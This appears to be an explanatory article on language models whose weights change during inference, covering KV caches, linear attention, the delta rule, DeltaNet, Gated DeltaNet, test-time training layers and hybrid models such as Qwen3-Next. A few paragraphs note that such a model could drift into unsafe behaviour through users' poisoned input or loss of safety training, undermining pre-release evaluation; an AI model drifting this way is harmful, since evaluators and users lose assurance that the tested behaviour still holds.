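# Test-time training and fast-weight memory: models whose weights change while they run

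## Context, weights and state that changes during inference

Test-time training is a family of methods in which a neural network keeps adjusting some of its parameters during use, training on the incoming text or images. In fast-weight memory, a closely related approach, the network's short-term memory consists of weights that it rewrites as input arrives. Nearly all deployed language models instead follow what Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, call "train-then-infer", in which a developer optimises a model, freezes it, and then only runs it. How much this difference matters for safety depends on where a model stores what it picks up in use, and how long it stays there.

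Suppose a user asks an assistant to add a meeting on 4 March 2026 to a schedule, and the assistant writes 03/04/2026. The user, who is British, replies that the day comes first. For the rest of the conversation, the assistant writes 04/03/2026 and formats other dates to match. The same request now gets a different answer, so some state in the system must have changed, and where that state is stored depends on the architecture.

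### Where the correction sits

In ordinary use it does not sit in the model's parameters. A parameter, or weight, is one of the numbers (billions of them, in a large model) by which the network multiplies and adds up its inputs. Training sets these numbers a little at a time. In one training step, software runs the model on some text and computes a loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next, a token being a word or a fragment of one. The software then works out, for every parameter, which direction of change would bring the loss down, and moves the parameter slightly that way:

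θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and η for the step size. The developer stops taking these steps at release. Running the fixed model on new input after that is called inference.

Telling a chatbot that it did well doesn't change its weights, as *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, points out. The article considers this good for now, because bad actors could easily corrupt a model that updated on every piece of feedback. A more ordinary problem is that if a developer trained the assistant on the date correction, it would probably put the day first for everyone, including Americans. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) makes a similar point about a chatbot that its developer fine-tunes every hour on the latest information. The model changes over time, but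 at any given moment every user gets the same model.

So the correction has to live somewhere else. Most current language models are transformers, and the part of a transformer that carries information from one token to later ones is attention. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, set out the mechanics in a primer for neuroscientists. For each token, an attention layer computes three vectors by multiplying the token's internal representation by three weight matrices, all of them fixed after training. The vectors are a query, a key and a value. The layer appends the key and the value to a store of all the earlier ones, which engineers call the key-value cache or KV cache. It then compares the current query with every stored key, turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to one (the softmax function does this), and outputs the weighted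 average of the stored values:

yₜ = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₜvₜ

The correction "the day comes first" enters the cache as keys and values. About a hundred tokens later, the model is about to write a date, and its query matches those keys well. Suppose the score is 4 for the correction and 1 for each of two irrelevant tokens. Softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, so the output is mostly the correction's value, and the model writes the day first. A real model spreads this process over many layers and parallel attention heads, and no single cache entry is the correction. Throughout, the parameters stay fixed, while the cache starts empty and grows with every token.

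A recurrent network does the job differently. It keeps a hidden state, a vector s of fixed length, and mixes each new input x into it:

sₜ = σ(A sₜ₋₁ + B xₜ)

where A and B are weight matrices that training has fixed and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The state usually starts at zero. Here the correction has no entry of its own. It is a change in the numbers of s, blended with everything else the user has typed, and enough later input can wash it out. That is the price of a memory that never grows. Irie and Gershman note that practitioners no longer use this plain form, but its descendants with gates and simpler recurrences are common, and the designs that concern us here come from the same family.

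A transformer's use of the correction is called in-context learning. The context consists of the tokens the model has received or produced in the current session, together with the cached activations computed from them. A session is one bounded use of the model, such as a conversation, a document or a task.

### The usual distinction and the practice built on it

As a standard rule of thumb, a shift in behaviour that comes from context ends when the context does, while a change to the weights lasts until somebody changes them again. In a new conversation, the assistant goes back to writing 03/04/2026. *Cortex* (2026), which is about moving information from the context into the weights, measures this dependence on context as the "context gap", which compares a model's performance on relevant queries with the context present and with it absent. If the assistant formats nearly every date correctly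 after the correction and hardly any in a new conversation, the gap is large and the correction was held in the context.

The rule has exceptions on both sides. Many assistants do seem to remember a user's preferences from one week to the next. According to the Transformer article, Anthropic's Claude product stores chat information in a separate database and consults it when needed, much as it would an attached file. The weights don't change, and the text comes back into the context each time. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) accounts for this by classifying 48 ways of changing a trained model, with separate axes for what changes and how long the change lasts. A prompt typed once and a prompt that a company keeps in its production configuration work by the same mechanism, but the first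 lasts only until the end of the session and the second may last for a year.

The effect of context can also be described mathematically as a change to the weights. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that running a transformer block with a context is equivalent to running it without that context but with a small, low-rank change to the weights of one of its layers. The stored weights stay the same, and the equivalent change goes away with the tokens that produced it, so the rule of thumb that context doesn't change a model's weights still holds.

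Much safety practice depends on a model's weights staying fixed while it runs. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how developers' risk frameworks concentrate on assessing and mitigating dangers before a model's release, as do many regulatory efforts. Some monitoring happens after release, and the paper describes emerging norms for it, but most of the emphasis is on evaluation beforehand. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists the evidence that a released checkpoint (the saved file of weights) accumulates: a benchmark report, a red-team review in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, integration tests and, increasingly, an external sign-off. Each of these applies to one exact set of weights, so an operator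 who fine-tunes the model or edits a fact in it has to build the evidence again. Liu and colleagues have a reason to stress this burden, because they are promoting a method that leaves the released file recoverable bit for bit. Still, they concede that even with their method, the old validation does not carry over to the updated model.

One evaluation can stand for millions of conversations because each conversation starts from the same frozen model with an empty context. Evaluators can't try every prompt, and users will find prompts that nobody tried. But apart from randomness in sampling, the model refuses the same prompts in deployment that it refused in testing, and whatever one user talks it into does not carry over to the next user. Both depend on each new session starting from the version that the evaluators tested.

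*Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues against freezing a trained agent's policy (the rule by which it picks its actions) for the sake of safety. Because the world changes, a fixed policy either degrades or needs people to step in, and both carry risks. The paper acknowledges that developers can test a fixed policy exhaustively, catalogue its failures and establish its performance bounds before it runs. This is a reasonable argument for updating, but it doesn't show that tests of the old version still hold for the new one. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a paper about agents that plan with a learned simulation of their surroundings, uses the term "assurance renewal" for deciding whether an earlier safety claim still applies to a changed system. It warns that a successful update is not evidence that the system is still safe.

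Goemans and colleagues describe current language models as largely static, so they treat this as a future problem. They see two ways a model that keeps learning could drift from safe to unsafe behaviour. Malicious users could feed it poisoned data, or it could accidentally lose parts of its safety training while learning something harmless.

### Weights that change while the model runs

Fast-weight models change some of their weights during inference, so they don't fit the assumption above that weights change only in training. Their parameters are divided into slow weights and fast weights. Training sets the slow weights, and ordinary inference leaves them unchanged. Fast weights are rewritten as the model processes input, by a rule that is itself learned in training. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) describes a slow network that "learns to program its fast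 net".

Kim and Kothari (2026), in *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*, write the general form in one line:

Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, xₜ; θ)

S is the memory, x the incoming token, U the update, and θ the slow weights, which do not change as t advances. In a fast-weight model, some or all of S is a matrix W (or the matrices of a small network) through which the model passes its queries. In the earlier date example, the slow weights turn the user's correction into a key and a value as it comes in, and in many designs they also set how strongly to write. The update rule then changes W so that passing this key through it gives something closer to this value. When the assistant next has to write a date, the slow weights produce a query resembling that key, W returns something resembling "day first", and the assistant writes the date correctly. W can change at every token, thousands of times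 in a conversation, while θ stays as it was at release.

Some designs update their fast weights less often. The language models in *Universal Test-Time Training* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) split the text into chunks of 4,096 tokens and update the fast weights only at the end of each chunk. Until then, ordinary attention over a sliding window of 4,096 tokens covers the recent text. The correction would therefore be stored first in a cache, as in any transformer, and then be written into the fast weights at the end of its chunk.

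These models learn through two nested loops. The inner loop updates W on the current input, during both training and inference. In Cai and colleagues' models, it has the narrow objective of aligning the memory's output for a key with the corresponding value. The outer loop is the training that teaches the model how to make these updates, and its objective is the real task, such as predicting the next token. Its gradients pass back through the inner updates to the slow weights, which get better at determining what to write to the memory and how to retrieve it later. The outer loop runs only until the model is released.

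Outer-loop training largely determines what the inner loop is useful for. Kim and Kothari found some evidence for this by keeping the update rules of several models fixed and changing only the outer training. They added questions about facts the model had seen at least 4,096 tokens earlier. One model with 760 million parameters then answered 31.1% of the questions in BABILong, a test of facts buried in long text, compared with 25.6% for a copy trained on the same stories without the questions. The same update rule kept more of the relevant information once the slow weights had learned to use it better. However, each condition had only one training run, and Kim and Kothari say they can't attribute the gain specifically to the delay.

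"Fast" refers to how often these weights change, not how long a change lasts. Irie and Gershman's diagrams use one colour for short-term memory, which includes the fast-weight matrix W, the transformer's cache and the recurrent network's hidden vector, and another for parameters frozen after training. W functions as a weight because the network multiplies its inputs by it, but its lifetime resembles that of context if the system clears it between sessions. Cai and colleagues' models reset the fast weights to a learned starting value before each new sequence. This reset is a choice by the people who run the system, not a mathematical requirement. Whether safety practice should classify state by lifetime is a separate question.

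### Four kinds of writable state

Writable state here means anything that can change during deployment and influence later outputs. Niu and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for state that the system deliberately updates from feedback or test data. This excludes a KV cache or hidden state that merely evolves during normal inference. Their definition suits a survey of learning methods, but the broader one is more useful for safety, because a correction in the cache changes the assistant's dates just as one in the weights does. The broader definition also covers state that is easy to overlook, such as the attention caches and the inner optimiser's running totals that Cai and colleagues' models keep alongside their fast weights.

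Adapters and saved text notes are two further kinds of state outside the basic network. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that an operator trains and adds to a frozen model. The common form, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), represents the change to a large matrix as the product of two thin ones. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the adapter has about 65,000 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in the original matrix. The operator can store the adapter in a separate file and remove it from the model later. Saved text notes are the database entries from the chatbot example, such as "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY", which the surrounding software puts back into the context of later sessions.

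The last column of the table shows only the default case. For example, a cache is usually working memory. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory mechanisms, notes that a cache becomes long-term memory once someone stores it and loads it in another session.

| Kind of state | What writes it | What the date correction looks like there | When it normally disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| KV cache | The model's forward pass, which adds a key and a value for each token | Keys and values for the words of the correction | When the session ends or the server drops the cache |
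| Fast weights | The learned update rule, at every token or every chunk | A change in a matrix, mixed with everything else written there | At the reset before the next session; later writes may erase it sooner |
| Adapter | A training run on chosen examples | A small trained change beside the frozen weights | When the operator removes or replaces the adapter |
| Saved text notes | The software around the model, or the model through a tool | A readable line of text | When the user or the operator deletes the note |

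## Fast weights: a matrix rewritten by each token

Fast weights are probably the least familiar of the four kinds of writable state in the table, although the idea is thirty years older than the transformer. In 1987, Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut studied a network in which every connection had two weights that added together, one learning quickly and the other slowly. The fast weights changed through ordinary training. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, by Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, recounts this history and describes the setting as retraining a model.

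In papers from 1991 and 1992, Jürgen Schmidhuber used a second network to change the fast weights. For each input, this slow network computes two vectors and adds their outer product (the grid of every entry of one vector multiplied by every entry of the other) to the fast network's weight matrix. Gradient descent trains only the slow network, which learns what to write into the fast one. According to the 2021 paper, no network before 1991 had learned to do this, though Schmidhuber is one of its three authors and has an interest in that claim.

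Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016), in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, came back to the idea with an argument from biology. Synapses change on many time scales, so artificial networks might also benefit from a memory that outlasts a neuron's momentary activity but changes much faster than ordinary weights. They added a fast matrix A to a recurrent network with hidden vector h:

A(t) = 0.95 A(t−1) + 0.5 h(t)h(t)ᵀ

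The last term is the outer product of the hidden vector with itself. The factor 0.95 shrinks everything already in the matrix at each step, so about 36% of a write remains after 20 steps. In one test, the network read a string such as c9k8j3f1??c and had to give the digit that followed the queried letter, here 9. With 20 hidden units, an LSTM (a standard recurrent network with gates) got 60.8% of the strings wrong, compared with 1.8% for the network with fast weights. With 100 units, neither network made any errors, so the fast weights mainly added memory capacity.

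Ba and colleagues also showed that multiplying a vector by A gives the same result as summing all the earlier hidden vectors, each weighted by its similarity to that vector and discounted for age. This is a form of attention that doesn't require storing the earlier vectors.

### Attention without the softmax

The same equivalence holds inside a transformer. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits Ba and colleagues with linking unnormalised attention to the fast-weight networks of the 1990s. It also credits Katharopoulos and colleagues (2020) with turning a transformer's self-attention into a fast-weight layer that needs less compute, now known as linear attention. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber made the correspondence explicit and used it to work out what such a layer can and can't store.

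The derivation takes only a few lines. Each token yields a key k, a value v and a query q, as in ordinary attention, and the score of a stored key is its dot product with the current query, k·q. If we leave the softmax out and use these raw scores as weights, the output is

yₜ = v₁(k₁·qₜ) + v₂(k₂·qₜ) + … + vₜ(kₜ·qₜ)

Each term v(k·q) equals (vkᵀ)q, where vkᵀ is the outer product of the value and the key. The query is the same in every term, so it can move outside a bracket:

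yₜ = (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₜkₜᵀ) qₜ

Nothing in the bracket depends on the query. The layer can therefore build the sum as the text comes in, in a matrix S that starts at zero, and discard each key and value once it has added them:

write: Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

read: yₜ = Sₜqₜ

The outputs are exactly those of attention without the softmax. S is a fast-weight matrix, and every token changes it. Attention with the softmax can't be computed this way, because the exponential of a score doesn't split into a finite set of factors for the key and for the query. Katharopoulos and colleagues replaced the exponential with a product of two simpler functions, one of the key and one of the query. Many later models omit these functions and use the keys and queries directly, as above.

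S takes much less memory than a key-value cache when the input is long. If each key and value has 128 numbers, S has 16,384 entries for one attention head, whether the model has read ten tokens or 100,000. The cache for the same head would hold 25.6 million numbers after 100,000 tokens.

One drawback is a less selective lookup. In the earlier date example, the softmax gave the user's correction 91% of the weight. Using the raw scores of 4, 1 and 1 as weights would give it 4/6, or 67%.

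The other drawback is that the matrix has limited capacity. Suppose S holds two pairs whose keys have length one. Reading with the first key returns v₁ + v₂(k₂·k₁), which equals the correct value, v₁, only if the two keys are perpendicular. In a space of d dimensions, at most d vectors can be mutually perpendicular, so some interference is unavoidable beyond d associations. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber tested this with random key-value pairs and keys of 64 numbers. Linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs. Softmax attention, which stores every pair separately, became hard to train fully only with more than 500.

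Additive writing also has trouble when the memory has plenty of room. In a second test, the model saw 40 key-value pairs drawn from 20 keys, so many keys received a new value partway through, and the model had to return the latest one. The memory could hold 128 pairs, but the additive rule still failed because it cannot remove old values.

### Correcting instead of adding

The remedy in the 2021 paper is the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. Before writing, the layer reads what the memory currently returns for the new key, S k. It subtracts this from the new value and writes only the difference, scaled by a write strength b between 0 and 1:

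S ← S + b (v − S k) kᵀ

The slow weights compute b afresh for each token, so training can teach the model to write some tokens firmly and skip others. (The update is also one gradient step on the squared error between S k and v, which is the starting point for test-time training layers.)

A small example shows the difference. Take the key k = (1, 0) with a first value of (2, 0), and let the layer store this pair at full strength in an empty matrix. Written row by row, the matrix is now

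S = [2, 0; 0, 0]

and reading with k returns its first column, (2, 0). Then the same key arrives with a new value, (0, 3).

- Additive writing adds the new value to the first column, and reading with k returns (2, 3).
- The delta rule with b = 1 finds (2, 0) in the memory, computes the error (0, 3) − (2, 0) = (−2, 3), and adds it to the column. Reading returns (0, 3).
- The delta rule with b = 0.5 adds half of the error, (−1, 1.5), and reading returns (1, 1.5), halfway between the old value and the new.

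If (2, 0) stood for "month first" and (0, 3) for "day first", the additive memory would give the assistant both instructions at once after the user's correction. The delta rule would replace the first with the second if the correction produced the same key as the original habit, but in a real model the keys would only be similar.

Similar keys also cause side effects. Starting from the matrix that returns (0, 3) for k, writing the value (1, 0) at full strength under a different key, (0.6, 0.8), makes the new key return exactly (1, 0). But k, which has a dot product of 0.6 with the new key, now returns (0.6, 1.92) instead of (0, 3). The delta rule stores the new association exactly, but it also changes the output for every other key that isn't perpendicular to the new one.

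The delta rule brought a moderate gain on ordinary text. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber trained language models of about 90 million parameters on Wikipedia articles and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among (lower is better). Additive linear attention reached 33.0, the delta rule 31.5, and a standard transformer 29.6. The gap between the two update rules grew much larger when the memory was carried over from each stretch of text to the next instead of being cleared. The additive model's perplexity rose above 260, while the best delta-rule model reached 29.4. Transformer-XL, a transformer built to carry a cache forward, reached 65.5 with a memory of the same size and 30.1 with one about eight times as large. Whether a fast-weight memory can keep running without a reset therefore depends heavily on how the layer writes to it.

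### DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet

The Delta Net, or DeltaNet, is a linear transformer that updates its fast weights with the delta rule. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) points out that each write therefore depends on the earlier fast weights, whereas in plain linear attention the slow weights compute each write without using what the memory already holds. This dependence made the original version slow to train, because a graphics processor had to finish one token before starting the next.

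Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, removed most of that obstacle. They rearranged the algebra so that hardware can compute the corrections for a whole chunk, usually 64 or 128 tokens, with a few matrix multiplications and pass only the resulting matrix to the next chunk. This gives the same results as updating token by token. They also scaled every key to length one, so that a write with b = 1 erases the memory along exactly one direction and preserves it along all the others.

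This let them train a DeltaNet of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. It did better than a transformer of the same size on reading-comprehension questions, with 37.4% correct against 31.5%, but worse at extracting specific facts from raw web pages, with 49.5% against 66.6%. Replacing two of its layers with full attention raised the web-page score to 71.0%, above the transformer's. The pure DeltaNet had scored 100% on synthetic key-value recall tests where a transformer got 94.1%, so scores on such tests are a poor guide to how well a fixed-size memory handles real documents.

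Part of the problem is that the delta rule only clears space one key at a time. When a conversation changes subject, nothing removes the old material until new keys happen to overlap with it. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, added a forgetting gate, a number α between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from each token and uses to shrink the whole matrix before the correction:

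Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + bₜ(vₜ − αₜSₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

With α near 1 this is the plain delta rule, and with α near 0 it wipes the memory. The gate scales every stored association by the same factor. If S returns (0, 3) for the key (1, 0) and a token with a perpendicular key sets α to 0.5, S then returns (0, 1.5) for the old key.

"Gated Delta Networks: Improving Mamba2 with Delta Rule" compares Gated DeltaNet with two other models to show what the correction and the gate each contribute. One is DeltaNet, which has the correction but no gate, and the other is Mamba2, a well-known recurrent design with additive writes and a gate. All three models had 1.3 billion parameters. Each had to find a single item, the "needle", in a text of about 4,000 tokens.

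| Needle and surrounding text | DeltaNet | Mamba2 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passkey in repetitive filler | 99.0% | 65.4% | 91.4% |
| A number in real essays | 18.6% | 56.2% | 92.2% |
| A long random identifier in real essays | 22.4% | 4.6% | 27.6% |

Repetitive filler gives a model little to store, so DeltaNet recalls the passkey almost perfectly and a gate can only hurt recall. Essays contain much more that might matter later, and DeltaNet stores it all until the needle is no longer distinguishable, while a gate frees up room. For the long identifier, which is a more complicated value, the correction matters more than the gate, although even the combined rule fails nearly three times out of four. Gated DeltaNet's score for a number in essays also fell to 29.6% at 8,000 tokens, perhaps partly because the models had trained on sequences of 4,000.

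On six retrieval tasks using real documents cut to 2,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet averaged 30.6%, ahead of DeltaNet's 26.2% but behind a transformer's 37.0%. Versions that alternated its layers with sliding-window attention reached 39.0% and 40.1%. More recently, Kim and Kothari, whose work on outer-loop training came up earlier, tested a publicly released 1.3-billion-parameter DeltaNet. It found single needles 80.4% of the time in texts of up to 8,000 tokens, but answered only 18.7% of BABILong's questions, some of which require two or three scattered facts. Even after their extra training on delayed questions, it reached 9.6% at BABILong's 8,000-token length.

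### Released models with fast-weight layers

Developers have mostly responded to these results by building hybrids, in which a majority of layers keep a fast-weight matrix and the rest keep a normal cache. Alibaba used this design in Qwen3-Next, a widely available model family, in September 2025. The vLLM project (2025), which makes software for running language models, announced support for it that month and described its mix of Gated DeltaNet and full attention. Raschka, in *hybrid attention*, describes a repeating pattern of three Gated DeltaNet blocks followed by one attention block, and considers this ratio more informative than the word "hybrid". In its own assessment, Alibaba Cloud credits the combination with strong results on contexts of up to 256,000 tokens.

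Qwen3-Next's hybrid design has stayed in use from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8, according to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026). That announcement, by a team that worked with Qwen on the release, describes an open-weight model from August 2026 that previews the architecture of Qwen4. The model has 48 layers, of which 36 use Gated DeltaNet and 12 use attention. A 1,000-token prompt therefore causes 36,000 updates to layer memories, not counting the multiple heads in each layer, while the main model's 125 billion parameters stay fixed.

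The Qwen Team's technical report, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), gives the same gated delta rule as above and refers to linear attention as "a fast-weight memory", citing the 2021 paper. Elsewhere it calls the same matrix a recurrent state. The team compared three smaller models, each with 25 billion parameters and the same training. Over nine benchmarks, the model with full attention in every layer averaged 49.9% and the Gated DeltaNet hybrid averaged 53.8%. The hybrid scored higher on eight of the nine. The team cautions that this comparison doesn't show which component was responsible. The benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, languages and code, but not recall over long texts. The team keeps the full-attention layers because it thinks they matter most for that recall.

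Moonshot AI took a similar route with Kimi Linear, whose weights it released in October 2025. The model cuts the size of the key-value cache by up to 75%, and its layers use a variant of Gated DeltaNet called Kimi Delta Attention. According to *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), Gated DeltaNet shrinks the entire matrix by one number, whereas Kimi Delta Attention has a separate forgetting factor for each dimension of the keys, so it can keep some features and drop others quickly. If all the factors are equal, the rule reduces to Gated DeltaNet. Both use a single number for the write strength.

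Hybrids built on Mamba layers, such as Nvidia's Nemotron-H and IBM's Granite 4.0, could also be on this list, because Mamba2's update is the additive write with a gate. Their developers don't usually call the matrix fast weights, but it has the same function. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have mostly not disclosed what they use inside their leading closed models, so any count covers only open-weight models.

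Models whose weights literally change during inference are therefore already routine. The earlier argument for relying on tests of a frozen model still applies to them, but only if S resets to zero at the start of each session.

The matrices in a hybrid help determine what the attention layers look up, so they are more than a lossy backup for those layers. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that in both Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 hybrids, softmax attention does the actual lookup, while linear attention helps construct the query. In the date example, the cache could hold the user's correction word for word, but whether the assistant consults it when it next writes a date could still depend on what the fast weights hold at that moment.

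## Test-time training layers

The delta rule takes one step of gradient descent on the memory's own error, so a DeltaNet layer is in effect a very small model that trains on the text while reading it. In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024; published at ICML 2025), Sun, Li and colleagues generalized this idea so that the small model can be any neural network. They started from the problem that a recurrent network has to compress everything it has read into a state of fixed size. Ordinary training similarly compresses much of the internet into a language model's weights, so they made the hidden state a model with weights W and each update a training step on the current token. They call this a test-time training (TTT) layer.

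The name comes from earlier work in computer vision, where a program trained on each test image before making a prediction about it. The image has no label, so the program needs a self-supervised task, one whose answer comes from the input itself, such as filling in a masked part of the image. Researchers used to design these tasks by hand, whereas a TTT layer learns its task in the outer loop.

### One training step per token

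Let x be the network's internal representation of the token that has just arrived. In the basic version, the layer does the following:

1. It projects x into a key k, a value v and a query q, as an attention layer does.
2. It passes the key through the inner model f and measures how far the result is from the value: ℓ(W) = ‖f(k; W) − v‖².
3. It computes the gradient of this loss with respect to W.
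4. It takes a step against the gradient: W ← W − η∇ℓ(W).
5. It passes the query through the updated model, and the layer's output is f(q; W).

The key and value come from the same token, so the inner task is to recover one learned view of the token from another.

If f is linear, so that f(k; W) = Wk, the gradient is 2(Wk − v)kᵀ and the update becomes

W ← W + 2η(v − Wk)kᵀ

This is the delta rule with a write strength b of 2η, so a step size of 1/2 gives b = 1. If the key has length one, the updated W returns exactly v for k. With a key of length two, the same step overshoots and leaves an error three times as large as the original, in the opposite direction.

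We can check this with the earlier delta-rule example, where W = [2, 0; 0, 0] returned (2, 0) for the key (1, 0) and the new value was (0, 3). The loss is 2² + 3² = 13, and the gradient is [4, 0; −6, 0]. Subtracting half the gradient from W gives [0, 0; 3, 0], which returns (0, 3) for the key, so the loss falls to zero. If the token's query is (0.6, 0.8), the layer outputs (0, 1.8).

### Which version of W to correct

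Batch gradient descent avoids the token-by-token wait that slowed down the original DeltaNet. It computes every gradient at the starting weights W₀ and adds them up. Sun and colleagues proved that with a linear f, a step size of 1/2 and W₀ = 0, this gives exactly linear attention. The proof is short. At W = 0 the memory returns nothing, so the error for each token is simply v, the gradient is −2vkᵀ, and the steps add up to

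Wₜ = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₜkₜᵀ

So additive writing and the delta rule can use the same loss and step size. They differ only in which version of W they measure the error against.

Sun and colleagues chose mini-batches of 16 tokens as a compromise. The layer computes all 16 gradients in parallel, using the W from the end of the previous mini-batch, and then applies them in order. In a model with 125 million parameters, on sequences of 2,048 tokens, switching from one large batch to mini-batches of 16 cut perplexity from 14.05 to 12.35. This was the largest gain among the changes that turned linear attention (perplexity 15.23) into their final design (11.09).

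With this compromise, the layer adds values that share a key within a mini-batch instead of replacing the earlier value with the later one. Suppose the values (2, 0) and (0, 3) arrive under the same key in one mini-batch, starting from an empty linear memory. Both gradients are computed from the empty memory, so the layer adds them and the key returns (2, 3), just as with additive writing. If the second value arrives in the next mini-batch instead, it replaces the first.

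A second theorem extends the framework to ordinary attention. Some learners have no weights. They store their training examples and answer a query with an average of the stored answers, weighted by each example's similarity to the query. If the inner model is one such learner, the Nadaraya-Watson estimator with a suitable similarity function, the layer computes exactly softmax attention, and the stored examples are the key-value cache. "Learning at test time" therefore describes a transformer's cache as well as a fast-weight matrix.

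### What the outer loop learns

In a TTT layer, the inner loop changes only W. The outer loop learns the rest of the network, including the three projection matrices, the starting value W₀, and a vector that sets the learning rate for each token. The learning rate η is a base value multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the token, so it works like DeltaNet's write strength. Because the inner updates are gradient steps, training the outer loop requires taking gradients of gradients.

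Every sequence starts from the same W₀. In Sun and colleagues' sample code, the layer creates a new inner model before processing the first token of each sequence, so the inner model's updates from one sequence do not carry over to the next.

A TTT layer's initial weights, W₀, are learned, whereas the memory in plain linear attention starts at zero. Learning W₀ made perplexity slightly worse (15.27 instead of 15.23), but the later improvements didn't train stably without it. To clear a TTT layer, an operator therefore has to restore W₀ from the checkpoint. Filling W with zeros would put the model in a state it never started from in training.

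### TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP

Sun and colleagues tested two inner models. TTT-Linear uses a single square matrix. TTT-MLP uses a two-layer network with a nonlinear function between the layers. Its middle layer is four times as wide as the input, so its two matrices hold eight times as many numbers as the matrix in TTT-Linear. Both versions rescale the inner model's output and add the input back to it, which keeps the inner training stable.

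They trained both designs at four sizes, from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and compared them with a transformer and with Mamba, the predecessor of Mamba2. With contexts of about 2,000 tokens, TTT-Linear matched Mamba and the transformer on a general collection of documents and did slightly worse than Mamba on books. At 8,000 tokens, both TTT designs did clearly better than Mamba for the same training compute, and they also did better on books at 32,000 tokens. The transformer still had good perplexity at 8,000 tokens, but it needed more compute to reach it.

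The models differed most clearly in how they used long texts. Later tokens in a book should be easier to predict, because the model has read more of the story. Mamba stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens, while TTT-Linear, TTT-MLP and the transformer kept improving up to 32,000. The transformer used 2.8 times as much compute at inference in this comparison. All these results are perplexities, though, and as Cai and colleagues point out, a model can lower its average loss without getting better at retrieval, where DeltaNet had fallen behind transformers.

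On Google's TPU chips, a training step with a 2,000-token context took 0.27 seconds for TTT-Linear and 0.30 seconds for the transformer. Much of TTT-Linear's speed comes from rearranging the algebra so that the chip never builds the 16 separate gradients, which made training more than five times faster. On a graphics processor, the time per token stayed roughly constant for the TTT layers as the context grew but rose steadily for the transformer.

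TTT-MLP was the better of the two on long contexts for the same amount of arithmetic, but its running time grew much more than the arithmetic alone would explain, because the processor keeps moving the larger W in and out of memory. Training also has to store old versions of W because the outer loop backpropagates through them. With 2,048 tokens and mini-batches of 16, that is 128 versions per layer, unless the software recomputes some of them. Sun and colleagues left open whether a more powerful inner model could be worth the extra time and memory.

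### Larger chunks and larger memories

In *Test-Time Training Done Right*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) traced the problem to the small mini-batches. A processor must fetch W from memory for each update, so with only 16 tokens per update, it can do at most 16 arithmetic operations per byte moved. An Nvidia H100 needs about 290 to stay fully busy. Existing TTT layers therefore often used less than 5% of a processor's capacity.

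Large-chunk test-time training (LaCT) instead updates W once per chunk of 2,048 to a million tokens. This raised utilisation to as much as 70% on an older Nvidia chip, the A100, and made much larger memories practical. LaCT's fast weights reach 40% of the model's parameters, compared with 0.1% to 5% in earlier designs.

The inner model in LaCT is a small nonlinear network with three matrices. Its loss, −f(k)·v, rewards an output that points in the same direction as the value, instead of penalising the distance between them. After each update, the layer rescales W to a fixed norm to keep it from growing. The best version also uses Muon, an optimiser that evens out the strength of each update across directions.

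In the text models, a chunk is 2,048 or 4,096 tokens long, and sliding-window attention covers the current chunk, as in the models by Cai and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues trained language models of 760 million and 3 billion parameters on sequences of 32,768 tokens. They gave DeltaNet the same attention window, but LaCT, whose memory was 18 times as large, predicted the later parts of these sequences better and retrieved facts more accurately. At 3 billion parameters, LaCT with Muon processed 4,300 tokens per second during training, compared with 5,100 for DeltaNet and 4,100 for a full transformer.

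The large memory seems to matter more than the chunks, at least for text. The chunked model did worse than a similar token-by-token model when its linear memory was no larger, and did better only with a larger nonlinear memory and Muon. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because language, unlike a set of images, has no natural chunks. On sets of images, a chunked linear memory did better than a token-by-token one of equal size.

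Large chunks also lose detail about token order. LaCT's optimiser can use momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, but it averages the momentum factors over the whole chunk. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) introduces E²-TTT, which keeps a separate learning rate, momentum and decay factor for every token. Because each factor is a single number, software can calculate in advance how much of each token's gradient would remain at the end of the chunk, then apply all the gradients in one step. Over 65,536 tokens, the result differed from a token-by-token calculation by less than two parts in a million. The largest models had 1.3 billion parameters. On a passkey test, E²-TTT stayed above 90% accuracy at eight times the training length, where the accuracy of earlier chunk-based methods collapsed.

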